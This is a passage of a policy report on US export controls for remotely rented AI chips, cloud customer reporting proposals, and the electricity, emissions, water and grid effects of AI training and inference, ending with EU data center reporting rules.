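This is the main argument for shared reporting. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers report each customer's total operations twice a year, either to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, or to accredited auditors. It also predicts that providers will need a platform for sharing information. The agency could add up the totals only if it knew which accounts belonged to the same company, so the reports would depend on good checks of beneficial ownership.

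Two reports a year would show afterwards that a customer had passed a limit, but a 90-day training run could start and finish between them. To learn of a run before it finished, the agency would also need a notice whenever a customer reserved a very large cluster. Sending reports to an agency would avoid some of the competition-law problems that could arise if rival providers exchanged customer details directly. The dispute over the Stored Communications Act would remain, so Congress might have to authorize the reports first.

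## What does US law now require of those who rent out AI chips?

As of December 2026, no federal rule appears to require cloud providers to identify all their customers or report large training runs. The Department of Commerce proposed both requirements in 2024 but does not seem to have finalized them. The main federal rule on rented AI chips is an export control that took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to foreign data centers that rent out a lot of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The requirement depends on computing capacity and applies equally to training and inference.

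### Why renting a chip was not an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need a license to leave the United States. Its rules also cover reexports, which move goods from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change who uses the goods or for what purpose within a foreign country. BIS has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need a license to receive these chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains.

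BIS did not apply these rules to renting. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion stating that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip stays where it is, and the customer receives only the results. A Beijing company that couldn't buy 1,000 H100s could therefore legally rent 1,000 in Malaysia.

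This distinction matters little in practice to a company training a model. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's long-time leader, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't obtain the chips themselves.

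### An unfinished rule on customer identity

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, directing the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers to hide where their attacks came from.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the plan to AI. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a very large and fast cluster.

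The department's January 2024 proposal combined the two orders. It would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and the beneficial owners of any corporate customer. Providers would also have had to verify the customer's identity and certify their procedures to the department every year. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed similar procedures. A provider that learned of a large training run by a foreign customer would have had 15 days to report it. The proposal left the department to set the technical criteria for these reports later and gave no fixed number of operations.

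The proposal was still pending in December 2024, when The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) suggested the department might update it before the end of the year. No final rule appears to have followed. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the training reports. Executive Order 13984 seems to remain in force, so the department could still finalize the identity-check requirements.

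### The AI Diffusion Rule and the H200 licenses

In the Biden administration's last week, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies. Large American cloud companies could have obtained a general authorization to build data centers abroad if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group.

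The AI Diffusion Rule would also have required a license to export the parameters of an unpublished model trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to JD Supra. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The withdrawal removed this training-compute threshold from US export controls, which are now based on chips and capacity.

When BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also warned suppliers that they might need a license to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if they knew the provider would use them to train models for Chinese customers for military-intelligence or weapons purposes. The warning applied only to training, and few suppliers would learn a model's purpose from a customer's order.

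In January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Applicants must list certain remote users of the chips, so the government learns who some users are before a sale, but only for chips sold under these licenses.

### Who needs a license under the November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts the supply of chips to data centers but does not treat renting them out as an export. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced chip needs a license if they have "knowledge" that it will go to a data center that gives companies from listed countries a significant amount of computing power. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows the earlier exception for cloud computing but doesn't abolish it.

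The listed countries are Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A customer counts as being from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in one. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Paris.

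A significant amount means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The table applies the rule to invented cases, each involving one data center and no other customers from listed countries. One thousand H100s have about 15.8 million TPP, and 500 have about 7.9 million.

| Case | Remote-access license? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier ships H100s to a data center in Japan, knowing that it will rent 1,000 to a Beijing company | Yes | The customer is Chinese and the capacity is above the limit |
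| The same data center will rent the Beijing company only 500 | No | The capacity is below the limit |
| A data center in Norway starts renting 1,000 H100s it already owns to the French subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | The chips' use has changed, and the ultimate parent is Chinese |
| A data center in Ohio rents 1,000 H100s to the Beijing company | No | The chips have not left the United States |
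| The data center in Japan rents 1,000 to a Chinese online shop that uses them only for product recommendations | No | Commercial recommender systems are exempt |

The Norwegian case shows that the rule can apply directly to a cloud provider. If a data center takes on a covered customer after receiving its chips, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs the license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale.

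The rule also counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If a provider rented a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Tokyo and 500 in Osaka, the rentals would exceed the limit only if the two sites were linked. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS would combine them, and to consider keeping the computing power for covered customers separate.

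According to Morrison Foerster, a foreign-made server that contains a covered American chip still falls under the rule, even if American parts make up only a small share of its value. A share that small often exempts other foreign-made goods from US export controls.

### What suppliers have to know

Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, as well as certainty. BIS can infer that awareness if a company deliberately ignores the facts or avoids learning them. A supplier that ships thousands of chips to a data center without asking about its customers therefore takes a legal risk, particularly if the press has reported that a Chinese company plans to rent chips there.

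The rule requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. This search is broader than the license test, which depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. For example, the search should reveal a Chinese investor that owns 30% of a Singapore start-up, but that investor might not be the start-up's ultimate parent. In that case, the start-up could rent 1,000 H100s without needing a remote-access license.

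A supplier will need information that only the data center has. It will probably ask the data center to name its large customers or to promise that none comes from a listed country, and may ask for updates with each new order. This is similar to a know-your-customer check, except that the supplier runs it and can refuse to deliver more chips. Resellers complicate the check because the rule also covers indirect access. A data center that rents 2,000 H100s to a broker has to find out whether the broker sublets them to a Chinese company.

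Data centers that already served covered customers above the limit when the rule appeared have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license. Those that keep serving these customers without one "face future export restrictions", which could cut off their supply of new chips. BIS decides applications case by case, so providers may get a license but can't promise customers that they will.

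The rule also now requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are, because BIS considers diversion to other countries more likely there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can thus ship H100s to its own data center in Malaysia without this license, but it still needs a remote-access license if it plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese customer.

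### No line between training and inference

The rule's stated purpose is to keep covered companies from using enough computing power for the "training or running" of advanced models. BIS lists possible military and intelligence uses, including weapons development and cyber-espionage. Many of these would need a finished model and a lot of inference, so a rule that covered only training would miss them.

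Treating training and inference the same way also makes the rule easier to apply. A data center operator doesn't have to decide whether generating text for reinforcement learning is training or inference, or work out which operations belong to which model.

The rule therefore covers much more than frontier training. A cluster just above the limit has only about a fiftieth of the H100s needed to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, but it could serve many users. At 10% utilisation, 760 H100s running the 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier example could generate about 13 million 500-token answers a day. Such a service could belong to a military planner or a homework app company.

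A low limit becomes more useful as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the limit will still cover a 90-day run that reaches today's frontier capability two years from now. After three years, such a run would need fewer than 200 H100s, and the rule would no longer cover it.

The limit is probably easier to avoid for inference than for training. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, and no data center would exceed the limit. The company could then run a separate copy of a finished model at each site and divide its users among them. It couldn't easily train one large model on all 7,000 chips, because the sites would have to exchange huge amounts of data at every step. If it did connect them closely enough, they might count as linked data centers.

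### How could a customer prove that it only recommends products?

The rule exempts only one use, "commercial recommender systems", which it defines by purpose. It gives online retailers and social media companies as examples. BIS considers that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. Without the exemption, a Chinese company the size of the retailer in the earlier examples would trigger the license requirement by recommending products to its customers.

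Congress was stricter about one recommender system in 2024, when it ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or see the app banned, partly because it was concerned that China could influence what Americans watched. The chip rule addresses a different danger, the use of computing power for weapons, espionage and cyberattacks, and a video recommender can do little to help with those.

A customer's line of business isn't enough to show that a use qualifies. Alibaba runs online shops and ByteDance runs social media apps, but both also train large language models. A customer can use the same chips for either kind of work and switch between the two without moving any hardware.

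Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s in Japan for recommendations, then uses half of them to train a language model. Those 1,000 chips alone exceed the limit. At 34% utilisation, they could perform about 7 × 10^23 operations in 24 days, roughly the compute used to train Llama 3 8B. The training would use about 3% of the chip-hours the retailer rented that year and would not change its bill.

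The data center could begin by asking the customer for a written declaration and a contract that forbids other uses. It could also ask for a description of the system and the right to have an auditor inspect it. A dedicated cluster would make checks easier, because the data center wouldn't have to separate the recommender's work from other jobs. These measures would probably deter an ordinary retailer, which has little reason to risk its contract, but a company determined to train a language model could still lie.

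Hardware readings might expose such a lie, because a recommender system spends much more of its time on table lookups than a language model does. The data center would need a classifier that separates recommender systems from language models, since the retailer also trains its recommender and detecting training alone would not be enough. The main hardware tests did not cover that distinction. Some newer recommenders use transformers, as language models do, which could make the two harder to tell apart.

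Inspecting the customer's code would give a clearer answer, but cloud contracts and encryption often prevent it. An independent auditor could examine the code and tell the data center only whether the use qualified. The auditor would need to repeat the inspection periodically, since the customer could change the program afterward.

The knowledge standard gives data center operators mixed incentives to monitor. If a classifier result indicates that a supposed recommender workload is actually language model training, the operator can't safely ignore it. Some operators may therefore prefer not to collect such evidence, although deliberately avoiding it also carries legal risk. BIS could reduce this problem by specifying which checks are sufficient and how often operators should repeat them.

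### Data centers on American soil

The rule leaves out data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. The Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates, in a report described by Rogelberg, that US data centers provide about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. ByteDance probably accounts for most of that. The center expects ByteDance to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from US providers by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Even 10,000 of Nvidia's older H100s would be 13 times the limit that applies abroad.

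These rentals are legal, and some may not serve Chinese AI laboratories. ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business, for example, and TikTok needs computing power to recommend videos. The estimate shows how much ByteDance may be renting but not how much of it goes to training.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also cited by Rogelberg, thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers outside the United States because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. If the rule leads foreign data centers to turn them away, some may accept that risk and use US data centers, where American authorities have more power to investigate but providers don't need a license to serve them.

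### How the rule came about and who has responded

BIS issued the rule without first asking for public comments, but is accepting them until January 19, 2027. The rule appeared during a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing chips to China. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) described the rule as the government's first policy response to the scandal.

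BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. When companies seek guidance, BIS staff will have to interpret terms such as "linked data centers" that another part of the government chose.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as an important step against loopholes that China had used for years, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But Huang told the Senate committee that remote access was "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole. BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 support him on the law, since both said that providers could offer remote access.

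Older contracts may lead to disputes. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data center projects "significant but contestable". A provider that relied on the advisory opinions could reasonably argue that it broke no rule by serving Chinese customers before November 2026. Morrison Foerster also expects the 12,000,000 TPP limit and the method of adding up capacity to be important subjects for comments.

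The rule may change where Chinese companies get their chips without greatly reducing the supply. Rogelberg reports that Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft report, expects smuggling networks to shift from Southeast Asia to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. In early December, after the rule took effect, the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that large Chinese cloud companies would double their leasing of overseas data centers between 2026 and 2029, so it evidently doesn't expect the rule to end such leasing. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export controls.

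### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority to regulate foreign customers' use of controlled chips over the internet, even if no chip crossed a border. The House of Representatives passed the bill on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology says that this authority would include computing power hosted in the United States.

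The bill would leave BIS to set those limits and decide which customers, chips and uses they cover. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that providers would need to verify customers and keep records of individual transactions. It also reports that two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsor the Senate version. The Senate does not appear to have passed the bill, which will expire if Congress takes no further action before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

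Congress could also add chip controls to the annual defense bill, which often includes unrelated measures. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8, and both houses still had to approve it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including a water resources act and a forestry act. None is specifically about export controls, though one of them could contain a provision on chips.

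### Rules in other countries

The EU, the UK, China and Singapore regulate cloud providers mainly for cybersecurity, and none of them appears to make providers report customers' AI training or obtain a license above a fixed amount of computing power. The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on those who develop, supply or use AI, while the NIS2 Directive requires cloud providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The UK has similar cybersecurity duties, and Singapore extended its Cybersecurity Act in 2024 to cover major cloud and data center services. China comes closest to checking every account, because its Cybersecurity Law requires real-name registration for many online services and its cloud companies ask customers to prove their identity. Those checks help the authorities identify who rented a cluster, but they don't show whether the customer trained a model on it.

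## Is frontier training the right thing to single out for environmental monitoring?

Environmental monitoring needs to measure the total impact of AI computing, so it can't leave out even a start-up with 64 chips. A kilowatt-hour used to recommend shoes adds as much to emissions as one used to train a frontier model. A frontier training run uses a lot of electricity for one job, but all other AI work together uses far more. Large training runs do deserve special attention because they can make a data center's power demand rise and fall sharply within seconds.

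### The electricity behind a training run

A provider can estimate a customer's electricity use from its bills:

electricity = chip-hours × power per chip × overhead factor

The power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by its server and network equipment. The overhead factor is the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour used for computing requires another 0.2 kilowatt-hours for cooling and power conversion.

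The run of 10^26 operations worked out earlier takes about 83 million H100-hours. At 1.4 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.2, it uses about 139 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or an average of 64 megawatts (MW) over 90 days.

That figure is probably too high, because 1.4 kW is close to the most that an H100 and its share of the equipment can draw. Epoch AI used almost the same inputs to estimate the electricity used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, but also accounted for average power during training usually being about three-quarters of the peak. With this correction, the 10^26 run uses about 106 GWh, or 49 MW on average. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 310 GWh, roughly the yearly energy use of a town of 4,000 Americans (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). The estimate depends on a guess of 246 million H100-hours, since xAI's public statements were vague.

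A PUE of 1.2 is also somewhat high for a modern AI site. The 2025 update of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* gives a US average of 1.145 for AI facilities, and Google reports 1.09 for its data centers. At Google's PUE, the run would use about 96 GWh.

The choice of chip matters more. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 150 MW of power, or about 1.8 kW per chip including cooling. A GB200 does twice as much work per watt as an H100. On such chips, the run of 10^26 operations would need only about 53 GWh. Older chips were much less efficient. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations and 1,287 MWh to train, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks. At that rate,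 the run would use about 410 GWh, nearly eight times as much as on the GB200.

A count of operations is therefore a poor substitute for an electricity meter, which every data center already has, but it does give a sense of scale. GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, would have used roughly 1,000 GWh on H100s or 500 GWh on GB200s. The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centers used 485,000 GWh in 2025, so that run would be 0.1% to 0.2% of the total.

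### How small prompts add up

The best public measurement of inference's electricity use comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, recorded the electricity used by the machines behind the Gemini assistant and divided it by the number of prompts. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh, ordinary processors and memory for 0.06, idle machines held in reserve for 0.02, and cooling and other overhead for 0.02. Counting only the chips in the most efficient data centers would have given 0.10 Wh. The study left out training, outside networks and users' own devices.

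A billion such prompts a day would use 240 MWh daily, or about 88 GWh a year. After about 440 days, they would have used more energy than the 106-GWh training run. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) calls this moment the inference crossover point.

The true total is probably higher, because a service's electricity use depends on the average energy per prompt, not the median. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few energy-intensive prompts raise the average. They also calculated it in an unusual way, ranking models by their average energy per prompt and taking the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. A very long request therefore affects the result only through its model's average.

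According to the IEA, generating video, working through a hard problem or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If one prompt in 100 used 500 times the median, or 120 Wh, the median would still be 0.24 Wh but the average would rise to about 1.4 Wh. At a billion prompts a day, inference would then use about 525 GWh a year and overtake the training run after 74 days. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) says its inference estimates exclude the searches, databases and other tools that an agent calls on, which could push the total up further.

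Google's figure is also a year and a half old. Elsworth and colleagues found that energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in the 12 months before May 2025, and the IEA estimates that energy use per AI task has recently been falling at least tenfold a year. Yet Ostrovsky estimated in July 2026 that a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 Wh. That includes a share of the energy for developing the model, so comparing it with Google's figure doesn't show whether answering a prompt now takes less energy. Despite the gains per task, electricity consumption at AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, according to the IEA.

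### How AI's energy divides between training and use

Published estimates of the split differ widely.

| Estimate | What it covers | Training and research | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's compute, 2025 | About 50% | About 50% |
| Epoch AI | Anthropic's compute spending, 2025 | About 60% | About 40% |
| Berkeley Lab | Power used by US AI servers, 2024 | About 35% | About 65% |
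| Berkeley Lab | The same, forecast for 2030 | About 20% | About 80% |
| *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* | AI computing power across the industry | 10–20% | 80–90% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate covers. Frontier developers do an unusual amount of research, while many other companies only run models that others have trained. Inference can therefore take half of OpenAI's compute and a much larger share of the industry's.

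The methods are also rough. Epoch AI took Anthropic's $4.1 billion for research from press reports and derived the $2.7 billion for inference from the company's reported profit margin, assuming that the whole cost of sales was compute. Berkeley Lab based its shares on information from a market research firm, and *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* took its 80–90% estimate from another source.

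Mistral, a French AI company, commissioned a life-cycle study of its Mistral Large 2 model in 2025. The programmer Simon Willison reports on his blog that training and 18 months of use together caused emissions equivalent to 20,400 tonnes of CO2 and consumed 281,000 cubic meters of water. Mistral's headline figures don't separate training from use, but its figures for a single answer can be used to estimate the split. A 400-token answer causes 1.14 grams of emissions and consumes 45 milliliters of water. If every answer had that ratio of water to carbon, use could have caused at most about 7,100 tonnes, or 35% of the emissions, because any more would have taken more water than the model's whole total. The rest would have come from training and other stages. *Expert Assessment*, by contrast, describes inference as the dominant source of operating emissions once companies deploy models on a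 large scale. Both may be right, since Mistral has far fewer users than OpenAI or Google.

None of these figures separates final training runs from experiments. Denain and Wu separated the two by estimating how many operations it took to train each released model and converting that number into dollars. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and, for most training, a utilisation of 15% to 35%. They then compared the result with the company's spending on research compute. The resulting shares are sensitive to individual models. MiniMax's share, for example, falls from 23% to 12% without its Hailuo video models.

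These shares give an estimate of how much of the world's AI compute goes to final frontier runs. Final runs take about 5% of OpenAI's compute, by the earlier estimate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. If all five resembled OpenAI, final runs would take at most about 2.5% of the world's AI compute. If they instead had Anthropic's larger research share and MiniMax's 23%, the figure would be about 7%.

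Final runs' share of electricity could be higher, because chips in a training run are busy more of the time. Berkeley Lab assumes that AI servers run at 80% of their computing capability in training but will reach only 20% in inference by 2030, and that an idle server draws 20% of its maximum power. If a busy server draws 75% of its maximum, a training server uses about twice as much electricity per hour as an inference server. Even if final runs used twice as much per chip-hour as all other AI work, their share would rise from 7% to about 13%. A regulator who monitored only final runs would miss most of AI's electricity use, probably more than 85%.

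The uncertainty in estimates of electricity use by ordinary inference is far larger than the electricity used by any frontier training run. Berkeley Lab based its assumption of 20% on conversations with industry experts because it found almost no measurements. When it raised both inference utilisation and idle power to 30%, its forecast of electricity use by all US data centers in 2030 rose from 649,000 to 782,000 GWh. The difference equals about 1,250 training runs of 106 GWh each. Measuring how busy inference servers are would therefore improve the national estimate much more than recording the exact electricity use of every frontier run.

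### From electricity to carbon and water

Emissions depend on where the electricity comes from. The table shows the same 106-GWh run with different supplies. The last row is an assumed figure for a grid that runs mainly on hydroelectric and nuclear power.

| Electricity supply | Grams of CO2 equivalent per kWh | Emissions from the run (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 490 | 52,000 |
| Average grid at Google's data centers, 2024 | 345 | 37,000 |
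| The same grid, after credit for clean-energy purchases | 94 | 10,000 |
| Low-carbon grid | 50 | 5,300 |

Moving the run from gas turbines to the low-carbon grid cuts its emissions by about 90% without changing the computation. The two middle rows differ only in accounting. A location-based figure reflects the power plants that supply the area, while a market-based figure credits a company for clean electricity it has paid for, even if it was generated elsewhere. Google's reported 0.03 grams per prompt is market-based. A regulator comparing data centers should ask for both figures, because clean electricity purchases alone reduce the run's reported emissions by almost three-quarters.

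Emissions estimates can differ considerably even for a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 154,000 tonnes, based on gas power. AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate* reports a Stanford estimate of 72,816 tonnes, less than half as much.

Emissions also depend on the hour when a job runs. If a grid emits 200 grams per kilowatt-hour at midday, when solar panels produce most, and 500 grams at night, a 1-GWh batch job to sort a company's documents would cause 200 tonnes of emissions at midday or 500 at night. A training run that continues day and night for three months would have emissions per kilowatt-hour close to the grid's average. Yearly averages like Google's don't show this difference, so a company gets no credit for moving a job to a cleaner hour.

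Water use depends mainly on cooling and on the power plant. Epoch AI assumes 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour at the data center and about 0.6 at a gas-fired plant, or about 250 million liters for the 106-GWh run. Google's average of 1.15 liters per kilowatt-hour gives about 100 million liters, but it covers only cooling and applies only to the electricity used by computing equipment. Air cooling can bring water use at the site close to zero, and Google plans to use it in new data centers in dry areas, but water cooling often needs less electricity. A rule that counted only water or only electricity could encourage companies to use more of the other.

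Electricity meters don't capture the emissions from manufacturing hardware. In Google's study, non-electricity emissions, mostly from making the hardware, account for 0.010 of the 0.033 grams per prompt, or about 30%. With location-based figures for electricity, their share would be only about 11%. Elsworth and colleagues divide these emissions among prompts by machine time. A cloud provider could do the same for its customers, because its bills already show how many hours each customer used each type of chip.

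Some environmental harm is purely local. Ostrovsky reports that after xAI installed gas turbines at the data center where it trained Grok 4, nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in nearby Memphis neighborhoods. The turbines would have polluted the air just as much if the chips had been answering prompts instead.

### Sudden swings in power demand

Training does differ from other work in how quickly its power demand changes. Each time the chips in a large run pause together to exchange results, an H100's power draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper proposing a new power supply for AI servers.

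*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates the effect on a grid. An H100 draws about 700 watts when busy and 100 when idle, a difference of 667 watts per chip including power supply losses. With 38,000 chips in step, demand would rise and fall by about 25 MW, half the run's average, every few seconds or faster. The IEA likewise reports repeated swings of more than 50% of rated capacity within a second at AI data centers.

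Grid operators have to keep supply and demand in balance at every moment. In a large grid, generators in distant regions can oscillate against each other, with each cycle taking one to ten seconds. A load that rises and falls at the same rate can strengthen these oscillations, much as well-timed pushes move a swing higher. Training steps of one to ten seconds fall in this range.

Only part of each jump in power acts at the critical rate. A load that switches between high and low power is mathematically the sum of many smooth waves, the slowest of which repeats once per training step. For 100,000 chips that compute for 80% of each step, the full jump is 66.7 MW, but the slowest wave rises and falls by only 24.9 MW around the average. For 38,000 chips, that wave would rise and fall by about 9.5 MW. These figures assume that the chips are perfectly synchronized, and real runs may be less regular.

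*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) warns that rapid swings in load can wear out the shafts of power plant turbines, and that AI companies are concentrating the load at single sites of 300 MW to 10,000 MW. *EasyRider* reports that some new data center projects have already failed to win approval because of the instability that training can cause.

*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) explains that inference should cause smaller swings in power demand than training, because fewer servers work in step. But the IEA attributes large, rapid swings to both training and inference. A grid operator would therefore do better to measure the power at each large site several times a second than to rely on the provider's description of the work.

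A training-compute threshold would be a poor trigger for such measurements. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 34% utilisation performs 10^25 operations in less than four days and 10^26 in about 34 days. The power swings are equally large in both runs, because they depend on how many chips run in step, not on how long they run. A threshold based on a site's power or chip count would cover both runs.

Engineers can also reduce the swings in power demand without knowing anything about the customer. The power supply proposed in *EasyRider* stores energy in each rack and spreads an abrupt drop in demand over tens of seconds. The IEA expects data centers to install 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, partly for this purpose. Batteries smooth demand but don't reduce total electricity use.

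### Can training wait or move?

Researchers disagree about how far training could adapt to grid conditions. Cruzes rates training as the hardest kind of AI work to move, inference as moderately portable and batch analysis as the easiest. *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support* (2026) treats training as a flexible load that could help keep a grid stable after a sudden disturbance.

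A developer can pause a training run because it saves copies of the model during training. Ostrovsky cites a calculation that the US grid could handle another 76 gigawatts of demand if data centers cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, during the hours when demand is highest. A site that runs constantly could do this by shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year, or by running at half power for 44 hours. Even if all 22 hours fell within a 90-day training run, they would delay it by only about 1%.

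The obstacle is the cost of leaving chips idle. At AWS's price of $5.19 an hour, 38,000 H100s cost about $4.3 million for 22 hours. The electricity saved would be worth only about $90,000 to $220,000 at the $0.08 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes. Ostrovsky says that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. A faster grid connection could make the idle time worthwhile, because a new site that opens months earlier gains far more than a day of computing. The IEA suggests that grid operators offer faster connections in return for flexibility.

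Lowering chips' power sacrifices less computing than turning them off. Ardestani and colleagues found that lowering a GB200's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts left its memory speed unchanged, while a limit of 800 watts cut it by 15%. Meta planned its cluster to run chips at 80% of their maximum power, because the same power supply could then run more chips and do more work in total. Operators have to lower the limit for whole groups of chips at once, since one slow chip delays the rest. But Meta's engineers regard unused power as lost computing capacity, which costs them more than the electricity, so they have little reason to cut power further without payment.

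Developers have more flexibility over where to train than when, at least before a run begins. Training doesn't have to happen near users, so a developer can choose any site with enough chips and power. Once the run has started, moving it would require another cluster of the same size. Developers may also spread future runs over several data centers linked by fiber-optic cable, according to Ostrovsky, but each site would need very fast connections to the others.

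The best time to influence a frontier run's emissions is therefore when the developer reserves the cluster. In the example above, choosing the low-carbon grid instead of gas turbines would cut emissions by about 47,000 tonnes. The actual reduction could be smaller if that grid had no spare electricity, because other customers might then have to use more power from gas.

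## What do energy and environmental reporting rules record about AI?

Neither the EU nor the US appears to have a reporting rule that shows how much electricity AI uses. EU law requires data centers to report their total electricity and water use, but not what their computers were used for. The AI Act requires developers to document the energy consumption of each general-purpose model, which in practice mostly means the energy used to train it. US rules are patchier, and some of the most specific concern a site's connection to the grid. Cloud providers could supply much of the missing information, because they measure their electricity use and know who their customers are.

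### The EU's data center database

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires data center operators to report on their energy use. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details and applies to data centers whose computing equipment has a combined rated power of at least 500 kW. About 360 H100s reach that threshold at 1.4 kW per chip. The threshold applies to the whole data center, so the start-up's 64 chips are covered if the data center they are in meets it.

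Operators report on each site by May 15 each year, covering the previous calendar year. They give the site's total energy consumption, the part used by computing equipment, and the water that entered the site. They also report reused heat, refrigerants, renewable energy, and any services the site provides to the grid.

None of these indicators describes the computing itself. The closest is the type of data center: "enterprise" if it serves only its owner, "colocation" if customers install their own servers, or "co-hosting" if they use the operator's. A typical cloud data center is therefore "co-hosting" whether its customers train models or store photos. Operators also report the rated performance of their servers, but they can take it from a table of ordinary processors, so it may reveal little about accelerators. Yearly data traffic is a slightly better clue, since a training cluster exchanges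 little data with the internet, but the single figure for each site combines the traffic of all its customers.

A colocation operator may not even know how much each customer used, because the regulation allows it to collect customers' figures through an anonymous internal system.

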